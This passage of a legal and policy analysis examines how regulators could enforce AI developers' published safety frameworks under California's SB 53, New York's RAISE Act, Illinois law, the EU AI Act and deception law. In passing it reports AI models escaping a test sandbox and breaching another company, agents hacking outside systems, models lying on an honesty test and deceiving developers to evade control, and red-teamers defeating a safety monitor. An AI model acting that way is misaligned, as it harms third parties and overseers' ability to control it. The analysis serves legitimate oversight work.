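A 1979 California case about a real estate agent's newspaper advertisements shows why the choice is difficult. Prosecutors wanted to count every copy of the newspaper as a violation. The appeals court calculated that the circulation of the *Los Angeles Times* alone could produce a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each statute, and held that this would violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the state. But it rejected the trial court's rule that each edition could be only one violation. Instead, it counted at least one violation per edition, plus one for each person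 who read the advertisement or responded to it.

Later courts made the number of violations easier to prove. In 1993, an appeals court let a judge count every misleading letter a lawyer had mailed to homeowners, without proof that anyone had opened them. In 2013, another accepted a count based on a percentage of the newspaper circulation and television audience for a tax preparation company's ads. The courts were reluctant to make the state identify every reader, because penalties for mass advertising would then be nearly impossible to obtain.

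### The multiplication in Johnson & Johnson

The California Court of Appeal applied these rules in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) to a company that had carefully targeted its audience. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon sold pelvic mesh, a surgical implant for incontinence and organ prolapse. After a nine-week trial without a jury, a judge found that Ethicon had knowingly concealed serious risks, including debilitating chronic pain, from doctors and patients.

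He counted each misleading communication as a violation, which gave 153,351 under the UCL and 121,844 under the false advertising statute. The second number was lower partly because that statute reached back one year less. He set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half of what the attorney general had requested:

(153,351 + 121,844) × $1,250 = $343,993,750

The table combines the violations under both statutes.

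| Communication | Violations | Penalty | On appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions supplied with the devices | 66,343 | $82.9 million | Upheld |
| Brochures and other printed marketing | 76,697 | $95.9 million | Upheld |
| Visits to the product website | 50,850 | $63.6 million | Upheld |
| Lectures and training for doctors | 111 | $0.1 million | Upheld |
| Patient events, press kits and other outreach | 47,629 | $59.5 million | Upheld |
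| Sales visits to doctors | 14,257 | $17.8 million | Removed |
| Meals with doctors | 14,228 | $17.8 million | Removed |
| Health fairs | 5,080 | $6.4 million | Removed |

The appeals court removed the last three categories because the state had no evidence of what anyone said. Ethicon had trained its sales staff to deliver uniform messages, and the trial judge inferred that they had done so. The appeals court thought the training was weak evidence of what was said in a particular conversation months or years later, especially without a script. The state's accountant admitted that he did not know whether mesh had come up at the meals. Removing the three categories reduced the total penalty to $302,037,500.

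The court did accept the state's count of brochures that sales representatives ordered, although some may never have reached a doctor. The judges said a discount for undelivered brochures would have been desirable, but Ethicon had no records of how many it distributed and never proposed a way to calculate the discount. A company with poor records may therefore have difficulty challenging an inflated count.

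Ethicon wanted the court to count days, or to use the rate at which patients needed further surgery. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, argued for counting the consumers a company advertised to, because advertising is a process that can involve several communications. The Chamber's objection has some force, since a patient who read two brochures and visited the website once could account for three violations under each statute, though she made only one decision about surgery. But Ethicon distributed each communication to help sell the product, and counting communications gives a company a reason to stop repeating a false claim.

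The appeals court held only that this judge had not abused his discretion by counting communications, so another judge could reasonably choose a different unit.

### One false sentence, four totals

Suppose an AI developer publishes the false sentence about testing every model in three documents on its website. The sentence stays up for 200 days, 40,000 Californians read it, and 5,000 of them then buy a subscription. At the UCL maximum of $2,500, the possible totals are:

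| Unit | Violations | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement | 3 | $7,500 |
| Day | 200 | $500,000 |
| Sale | 5,000 | $12.5 million |
| Viewer | 40,000 | $100 million |

The highest total is more than 13,000 times the lowest for exactly the same conduct. Adding the false advertising statute could double each figure.

The attorney general would argue for counting viewers, citing the website visits in *Johnson & Johnson*. The developer would answer that Ethicon's website was aimed at likely patients, while its own pages were open to everyone, like a newspaper. Counting sales might be a sensible compromise, because sales relate directly to what the developer gained. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the jury counted teenage users, which is closer to counting viewers. The same dispute could arise under SB 53, which caps the penalty for each violation at $1 million.

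### Limits on excessive totals

A judge who accepts a large count can still set a low penalty for each violation, because the UCL sets a maximum but no minimum. At $50 per viewer, the developer would owe $2 million instead of $100 million. The statute lists factors for setting the amount, including the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted, whether it was willful, and the company's finances.

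The constitutional limits are looser. The US and California constitutions prohibit excessive fines, and the California Court of Appeal considered four factors:

- **Culpability.** Ethicon had concealed known risks for nearly 20 years.
- **Harm.** Some patients suffered permanent injuries, and the deception deprived others of an informed choice.
- **Penalties under similar statutes.** The parties cited only a federal limit of $1 million for violations involving medical devices, which favored Ethicon.
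- **Ability to pay.** The penalty was less than half of one percent of Johnson & Johnson's $70.4 billion net worth.

Ethicon also argued that it had no fair warning of such a large penalty. The court replied that the maximum penalty per violation had been in the statutes for decades, and that the total was large mainly because Ethicon had repeated its deceptive statements thousands of times. In 2023, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal.

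These factors would probably protect a small developer that made a careless error much more than a large one that ignored warnings from its own staff.

### Injunctions, corrections and repayment

An injunction orders a company to stop a practice or to do something specific. It is the main remedy under the UCL, but proving a violation does not guarantee one. The judge in the Ethicon case refused to issue an injunction because the company had corrected many of its instructions in 2015 and was already revising its labels under a settlement with other states. He also worried that ordering new labels without federal approval could cause the company to violate federal law. An AI developer that corrects its website before trial could make a similar argument, though it would still face penalties for the period before the correction.

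People sometimes continue to believe a false claim after a company stops making it, so an order may also require the company to correct it. The maker of Listerine had advertised the mouthwash as a cold remedy for decades. In the 1970s, the FTC ordered the company to state in future advertisements that Listerine would not help prevent colds or sore throats, and a federal appeals court upheld the requirement in 1977. An AI developer might similarly have to tell customers which models it had not tested.

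Restitution and disgorgement can produce quite different sums. If the 5,000 subscribers in the example each paid $200, full refunds would cost the developer $1 million, but disgorgement would cost it only $300,000 if that was its profit on those subscriptions. Refunds may also be smaller than the purchase price, since the customers received a working product and a court may deduct its value.

### Whether outside assessors catch later breaches

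Outside assessors have a poor record under the older FTC orders. PricewaterhouseCoopers gave Facebook a favorable assessment for a period when, according to the government, the company was violating its order. Twitter's order also required regular outside assessments, but the practice became public when the company itself disclosed it after about six years. A graduate student and a newspaper exposed Google's tracking of Safari users while Google was under an FTC order.

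Part of the problem was that assessors depended on what the company told them. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook never told its assessor that how strictly Facebook enforced its rules depended partly on a developer's financial value, and none of the assessments mentioned the practice. An assessor who checks whether a company has an enforcement procedure could easily miss that the company applies it selectively.

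The 2019 settlement was meant to fix this. According to the FTC, Facebook's assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, without relying mainly on management's assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who reports every quarter to the board's privacy committee. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance. A false certification can bring civil and criminal penalties.

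Some evidence suggests that the stronger rules helped. In May 2023, the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the revised order and cited weaknesses that the new assessor had found in its privacy program, according to Tech Policy Press. Meta disputed the allegations. One case is weak evidence, and the known failures may also make assessors look worse than they are, because the public may never learn of problems that an assessor catches and the company quietly fixes.

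## The laws that reach an AI developer's published safety framework

An enforcer can take an AI developer to court over its safety framework in two ways. It can treat the framework as a public promise and bring a deception case, as the FTC did over promises made by Schein and Zoom. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has also been able to sue a large developer simply for not following its own framework.

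### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more joined that September. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish reports on significant new models. The document set no penalties and assigned no agency to check compliance.

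Some lawyers argued at the time that the FTC could enforce the commitments anyway. Each company had made a public statement about its own safety practices, and if it then released a model without the promised testing, it would have misrepresented those practices. Section 5 makes no exception for voluntary promises, and Schein's brochures were also voluntary.

This works well for a commitment to test, and less well for one to invest in security. An enforcer would also have to deal with some limits in the document:

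- The commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than those already on the market in mid-2023.
- The companies made them to the government, so a developer could say that they had no effect on its customers.
- The companies intended them to last only until regulations covered substantially the same issues. A developer could now argue that SB 53 or the European Union's AI Act has replaced them.

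The FTC does not appear to have charged any developer with breaking these commitments. In January 2024, its staff warned AI companies that they could be liable for breaking their promises about privacy and confidentiality. Its cases since then have mostly concerned claims about products. In 2024 it alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. It also alleged that IntelliVision had claimed to train its facial recognition software on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people. These cases suggest that the FTC will check a claim about testing or training against a company's records. But both companies made their claims to sell a product, so a case over a promise about catastrophic risk would go further than these did.

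### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company agreed to:

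- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody can enforce it directly. But a statement can be deceptive without being legally binding, and the wording here helps an enforcer. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is firmer than an ambition. They also said the controls would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which helps to answer the objection that they were addressing only the government.

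The promises about an auditor and a board committee are the easiest to test, because a company either has them or doesn't. But the accord sets no deadline for either, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore claim to have complied after hiring a friendly evaluator for a week.

The companies also agreed to controls ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Taken literally, this is a guarantee, and a single incident would break it. A court would more likely read it as describing the controls' purpose, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other companies' systems.

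An enforcer would have a stronger case if a company advertised that it follows the accord but had no outside auditor. Such advertising would resemble Google's claim to follow the Network Advertising Initiative's code. The FTC may be reluctant to make the president's voluntary accord binding, but a state attorney general could bring the case without the FTC.

### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the statute. The law covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

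A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including:

- the capability thresholds it uses and how it assesses them;
- the safeguards it applies as a result;
- its review of those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- its use of outside evaluators;
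- its protection of unreleased model weights;
- the risk that a model it uses internally will evade oversight.

SB 53 does not set the thresholds or specify how good the safeguards must be. A developer that promised one weak test and ran it would probably comply. The law therefore gives developers some reason to promise little, although they can no longer leave these subjects out of their frameworks.

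The duty is also limited to catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A developer's promise about the mental health of teenage users falls outside this definition, so an enforcer would have to use deception law.

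The same problem arises if a developer publishes two documents. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. SB 53 may not oblige the company to keep a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can do this in a system card. This gives an enforcer a dated account of compliance for each model to compare with the company's records. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years.

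### The ban on false statements and the good-faith exception

SB 53 separately prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

The good-faith exception applies only to this ban. It protects a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a framework requires a biological weapons test on the final version of every model. The staff test an earlier version by mistake, and the company checks with them before announcing that it followed its framework. The exception may excuse the announcement but not the missing test, because failing to follow the framework is a separate violation.

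The table compares what an enforcer has to prove in each kind of case.

| Element | Deception under Section 5 | False statement under SB 53 | Failure to comply under SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning of the text | What a reasonable consumer would take it to mean | What the statement conveyed about the risk or the framework | What the framework required |
| Practice that fell short | Needed | Needed if the statement was about practice | Needed |
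| Likely to mislead | Needed | The statement must be false or misleading | Not needed |
| Materiality | Needed, but often presumed | Needed | Not needed |
| Good faith | No defense to an order to stop | A defense if the statement was also reasonable | No defense in the statute |

When the violation is a failure to comply, the attorney general does not have to show that anyone read the framework or would have acted differently. An AI developer therefore could not use ExxonMobil's defense that nobody would have cared about the difference, although it could argue that a trivial departure deserves a small penalty.

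The attorney general would still have to prove what the framework required and what the company did. Both may be hard to prove if the framework calls for safeguards that the developer considers "appropriate". Critics of OpenAI have already disputed what its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Changing the framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't prohibit weakening the framework, so a developer can drop a promise as long as it does so openly.

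During the 30 days a developer has to publish a change, the framework it follows can differ from the one the public can read. Suppose a developer drops a required test from its framework on June 1, releases a model on June 10 without running the test, and publishes the new framework on June 30. The developer would argue that it complied with the framework in force on June 10. The attorney general would answer that the law requires a developer to publish the framework it complies with, and that only the old one was public then. The attorney general's reading better serves the purpose of the law, because otherwise a developer caught breaking its framework could claim to have changed it the week before. But that reading gives the 30-day period less effect. If the developer also told customers on June 10 that it was following its published framework, that statement would be false on either reading.

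### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

California defines a reportable incident narrowly. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't use that law to obtain them.

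Employees may be a better source of evidence. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, which includes failing to follow its framework. They do not also have to show that anyone was in danger. If an employee proves that a report contributed to retaliation, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

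Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, except for any officer or director a report accuses. This should make it harder for an executive to say that a warning never reached senior management, a recurring difficulty in the cases against other companies.

### Penalties and who can sue

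SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and the share is smaller for the leading developers. The total would depend on how a court counted violations. The penalty provision covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing this penalty.

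SB 53 does not expressly let the attorney general seek a court order requiring a developer to follow its framework. The attorney general could probably seek one under the UCL's "unlawful" branch, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place. Private plaintiffs who lost money might also seek an order this way. A developer would reply that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law, but the text reserves only the civil penalty to that office. Courts have had little time to settle these questions.

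### New York's version

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also lowered the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

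The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. As the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows, the duty to comply with a framework, the ban on false statements and the good-faith exception are nearly word for word the same as California's. But there are some useful differences:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, where California asks how it "approaches" them. A vague framework would be harder to defend.
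- Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or having good reason to believe so.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, including extra reporting requirements. California gives no agency such a broad power.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay toward the office's costs.

The act has no whistleblower provisions, so New York's attorney general may have more trouble learning of a breach. It also creates no right for private parties to sue, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026).

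### Audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois passed the third of these laws and the first to require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a framework in the same words as SB 53. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to assess whether it has substantially complied with the law, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

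Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the law and the reasons for them, and assess whether senior staff have real responsibility for compliance. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the attorney general.

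A list of material deviations would be an excellent place to start an investigation. But the developer chooses the auditor and can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Facebook's assessors missed a practice that the company had not told them about, and an AI auditor could do the same. Latham & Watkins also expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit. An auditor with few potential clients has some reason to please them, even if no single payment depends on the findings.

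### The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The AI Act places duties directly on companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models in the European Union. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to meet them for models released before August 2025.

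The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to show how developers could meet the duties. Its signatories agree to write a safety framework, follow it and update it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the duties.

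Breaching a framework is less decisive under the AI Act than in California, because the violation is a failure to meet the Act's duties. The breach is strong evidence of that failure, particularly when the developer relied on the framework to show that it complied, but the developer can still argue that it controlled the risk by other means.

The Commission has other advantages. Signatories give it their full frameworks, while the public may see only summaries, and the Commission can demand documents or access to a model. The code also treats the theft of model weights as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, while California's attorney general does not have to prove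 either for a failure to comply.

| Law | What binds a large developer | In force | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Its own framework, plus a ban on false statements | January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | January 2027 | Attorney general; a state office for failures to register | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
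| Illinois SB 315 | Its own framework, plus annual audits | Registration in January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties to assess and reduce risk, which a framework can help to show | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

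### OpenAI's memorandum with California

OpenAI has also made safety commitments directly to an enforcer. Because it began as a nonprofit, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it restructured in October 2025. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

Under the memorandum, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. The nonprofit's safety committee keeps the power to require safeguards, including halting a model's release. OpenAI also agreed to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers.

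OpenAI's memorandum with Bonta is closer to a contract than to a blog post, because OpenAI made the promises in return for something it wanted. If OpenAI broke them, Bonta could probably rely on the agreement itself or on his powers over charitable assets. He would not need to find a consumer whom OpenAI had misled. But the memorandum does not bind any other developer, and breaching it would not be contempt because it is not a court order. It also concerns who makes safety decisions much more than what they decide. Minutes showing that the committee never saw a model's test results would therefore be good evidence of a breach. A bad decision would not be good evidence if the committee had studied the results.

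### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, with limited legal success so far. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December, Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order also led the Justice Department to create a task force in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

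The executive order also called on the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. The theory is that a developer can't obey such a law without deceiving its users. In July 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the proposal treats Colorado's AI Act and similar laws as implicitly pre-empted (displaced by federal law) wherever they conflict with federal regulation.

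EPIC, the privacy group that had complained about Microsoft Passport, objected that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. That seems mostly right, because a policy statement explains how an agency reads a statute but does not bind courts. A judge could still find that a particular state law conflicts with Section 5. Such a conflict would be very hard to find with SB 53, which regulates what developers publish and whether they follow it, not model outputs. A developer can follow its own framework and describe it honestly without deceiving anyone. The FTC's statement was still a proposal at the end of November 2026.

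However, federal pressure can weaken or stop state AI laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department against the original act. In Utah, the White House told a state senate leader that a bill similar to SB 53 was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate.

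Congress could settle the matter by statute. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The California, New York and Illinois laws mainly cover those subjects, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar would apply to laws already in force. The bill would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so a state could still sue a developer for deception over its framework even if it could no longer punish non-compliance directly.

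That version may not survive. In November, the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress.

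Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that companies need one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. His examples, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), include laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the data they would need to do it. His argument is much weaker for the safety framework laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from their heaviest duties. Latham & Watkins also expects that companies already complying with California's and New York's laws will need only modest adjustments to comply with most of Illinois's. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws,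 calling three years "a lifetime in AI". As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so the state laws remained in place.

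## Testing the clauses of an AI safety framework

Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its own framework, so an enforcer has to establish which document counts as the framework and what it commits the developer to do.

OpenAI has two overlapping safety frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own policy for risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) as its framework under SB 53, but still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

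SB 53 may not cover a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. An attorney general could argue that OpenAI's newer document incorporates the older one by referring readers to it for details of who approves releases. OpenAI could answer that it keeps the older document for practices that go beyond the law. The distinction matters less in a deception case, because both documents are public statements.

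### Seven kinds of clause

The table lists clauses from OpenAI's two frameworks, roughly from easiest to hardest to check. The first two come from the Frontier Governance Framework and the rest from the Preparedness Framework.

| Kind of clause | What OpenAI undertakes to do | Records that would help settle it | Likely defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Archived web pages; the internal approval of the change | The change was not material |
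| Security of model weights | Encrypt the weights, and control and monitor access to them | Access logs, system settings, security audits | The listed controls were only examples |
| Tests before release | Run automated capability tests on every covered model | Test logs that identify the model version; release records | The policy did not cover this release |
| Committee approval | Have a safety committee review the results and recommend what to do | Reports to the committee; dated minutes | Management can decide without the committee |
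| Capability thresholds | Decide whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability | Test scores; the committee's reasoning | It was a judgment based on all the evidence |
| Required safeguards | Reduce the risk from a High model sufficiently before releasing it | The internal report on safeguards; results of attempts to defeat them | The company's experts thought the safeguards were enough |
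| Pauses | Halt development at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards | Training logs; the dated safeguard standards | The model was not Critical, or the standards already existed |

Outsiders can use archived web pages to check most of OpenAI's promise to publish within 30 days. But they also need one internal date, because the 30 days start when OpenAI updates the framework.

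The security clauses resemble SolarWinds' Security Statement. OpenAI states without qualification that it encrypts model weights in storage and in transit, and an investigator with access to its systems could check whether it does. It commits less firmly to multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed logging, which it introduces with "e.g." If investigators found that one engineer could copy the weights without anyone else's approval, OpenAI could reply that it had listed such approval only as an example.

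OpenAI also states that it runs models in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with restricted outgoing connections "by default". In July 2026, two of its models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. The escape shows that the sandbox failed, but OpenAI may still have set it up as described, so the network settings in place during the escape would be better evidence of whether it kept its commitment.

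A promise to test every covered model depends on what "covered" means. OpenAI's policy covers new or updated releases that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. In doubtful cases, OpenAI itself decides whether the policy applies, through its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that Google DeepMind's framework raises a similar problem. The framework commits Google to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which looks like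 a material increase on any ordinary reading.

Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that it had conducted further evaluations before the launch. The group suspects that Google was running a new model, because it released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. This is reasonable but only an inference. The clause, as Gallagher quotes it, requires Google to evaluate the update but does not require it to publish the results, so test logs from before the February 12 launch would be a good answer to the allegation.

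Missing minutes from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would not by themselves prove that the company skipped a required review, because OpenAI reserves the right for its chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, to make decisions without the group's participation. But OpenAI also promises to document the reports the group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. An enforcer would probably do better to rely on this promise than on the group's role in approving releases.

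Capability thresholds are easiest to test when they contain a number. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher. The company replied that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, so the only dispute was over which models the threshold covered.

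OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity has no such number. It covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached it. An enforcer who merely disagreed with that judgment would have a weak case. But OpenAI also sets cutoff scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached the threshold. A memo showing that managers raised one of those cutoffs after seeing the results would be much better evidence.

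Whether safeguards are sufficient is also largely a matter of judgment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that testers spent 1,375 hours attacking a monitoring system that blocks dangerous requests. They found six techniques that defeated it on every sample request. OpenAI considered its other layers of protection and released the model. Someone else might have decided differently, but the framework leaves this decision to OpenAI. An enforcer should therefore focus on whether the layers existed and worked as OpenAI described.

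OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge lowering them, so it could not easily rely on this exception if it had made no announcement.

### When a developer must halt

OpenAI's pause clause requires the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has "specified" suitable safeguards and security controls. Taken literally, the company could satisfy this clause by writing a document. But another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a court that read the two together would probably expect the safeguards to exist as well.

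This clause has already become relevant. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that a model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, based on preliminary evidence. OpenAI paused some training that month, designated Astra its first Critical model on September 1, and began releasing it two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

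To decide whether OpenAI complied, an enforcer would need three dates: when OpenAI first had good reason to think Astra was Critical, when it specified the safeguards, and when it put them into effect. Training logs would show what OpenAI did between those dates. OpenAI would probably argue that its duty to halt began only when it formally decided that the model was Critical. Accepting that argument would give any developer a reason to delay the decision. OpenAI's framework also counts against the argument, because it also requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level.

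### One clause in four steps

A clause about keeping records can be easier to enforce than one about making good decisions. Suppose a developer copies a clause from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework that commits it to writing down why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

The developer publishes its framework under SB 53 on January 11, 2027, and releases a model on March 15. In the system card, it writes that it documented its justification "before release". In May, an employee tells California's attorney general that nobody had written the document by then. The attorney general sends an investigative demand and receives:

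- a five-page justification dated March 12;
- the file's history, which shows that someone created it on March 24;
- minutes of a safety committee meeting on March 12, which record that the committee discussed the test results and approved the release;
- a message from a product manager on March 23 asking a colleague to write "the launch memo we never did".

The attorney general can easily prove the statement with dated copies of the framework and the system card, which are already in hand. The developer may argue about what the framework meant, since the clause sets no deadline for the document. The system card is clearer because it specifies "before release".

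Proving the practice takes more work because the date on the document supports the developer. The attorney general needs the file history and someone who can explain it, since a file can have a late creation date if someone copied it from another system. The product manager's message makes copying much less likely, and sworn testimony from the manager and the colleague should settle the question.

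The developer will probably respond that the minutes were the written justification. This is a decent argument, because the clause does not require a separate memo. But the minutes do not include any conditions under which the justification would stop holding, so on March 15 the developer had no document that met its own clause, even if the committee had good reasons for its decision.

The missing document is enough to prove a failure to comply under SB 53, though a nine-day delay might deserve only a small penalty. An allegation that the system card was false could be more serious. The good-faith exception might protect an author who had checked with the safety team, but not one who knew there was no document. For an ordinary deception claim, the attorney general would also want evidence that the statement mattered to customers, such as an email from a hospital that asked about the justification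 before buying.

The false date on the memo is strong evidence that someone knew the document should already have existed, although it does not break the clause by itself. A developer that discovered the omission and wrote an honestly dated memo on March 24 would be in a much better position.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). But in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, so it was treating the model as High.

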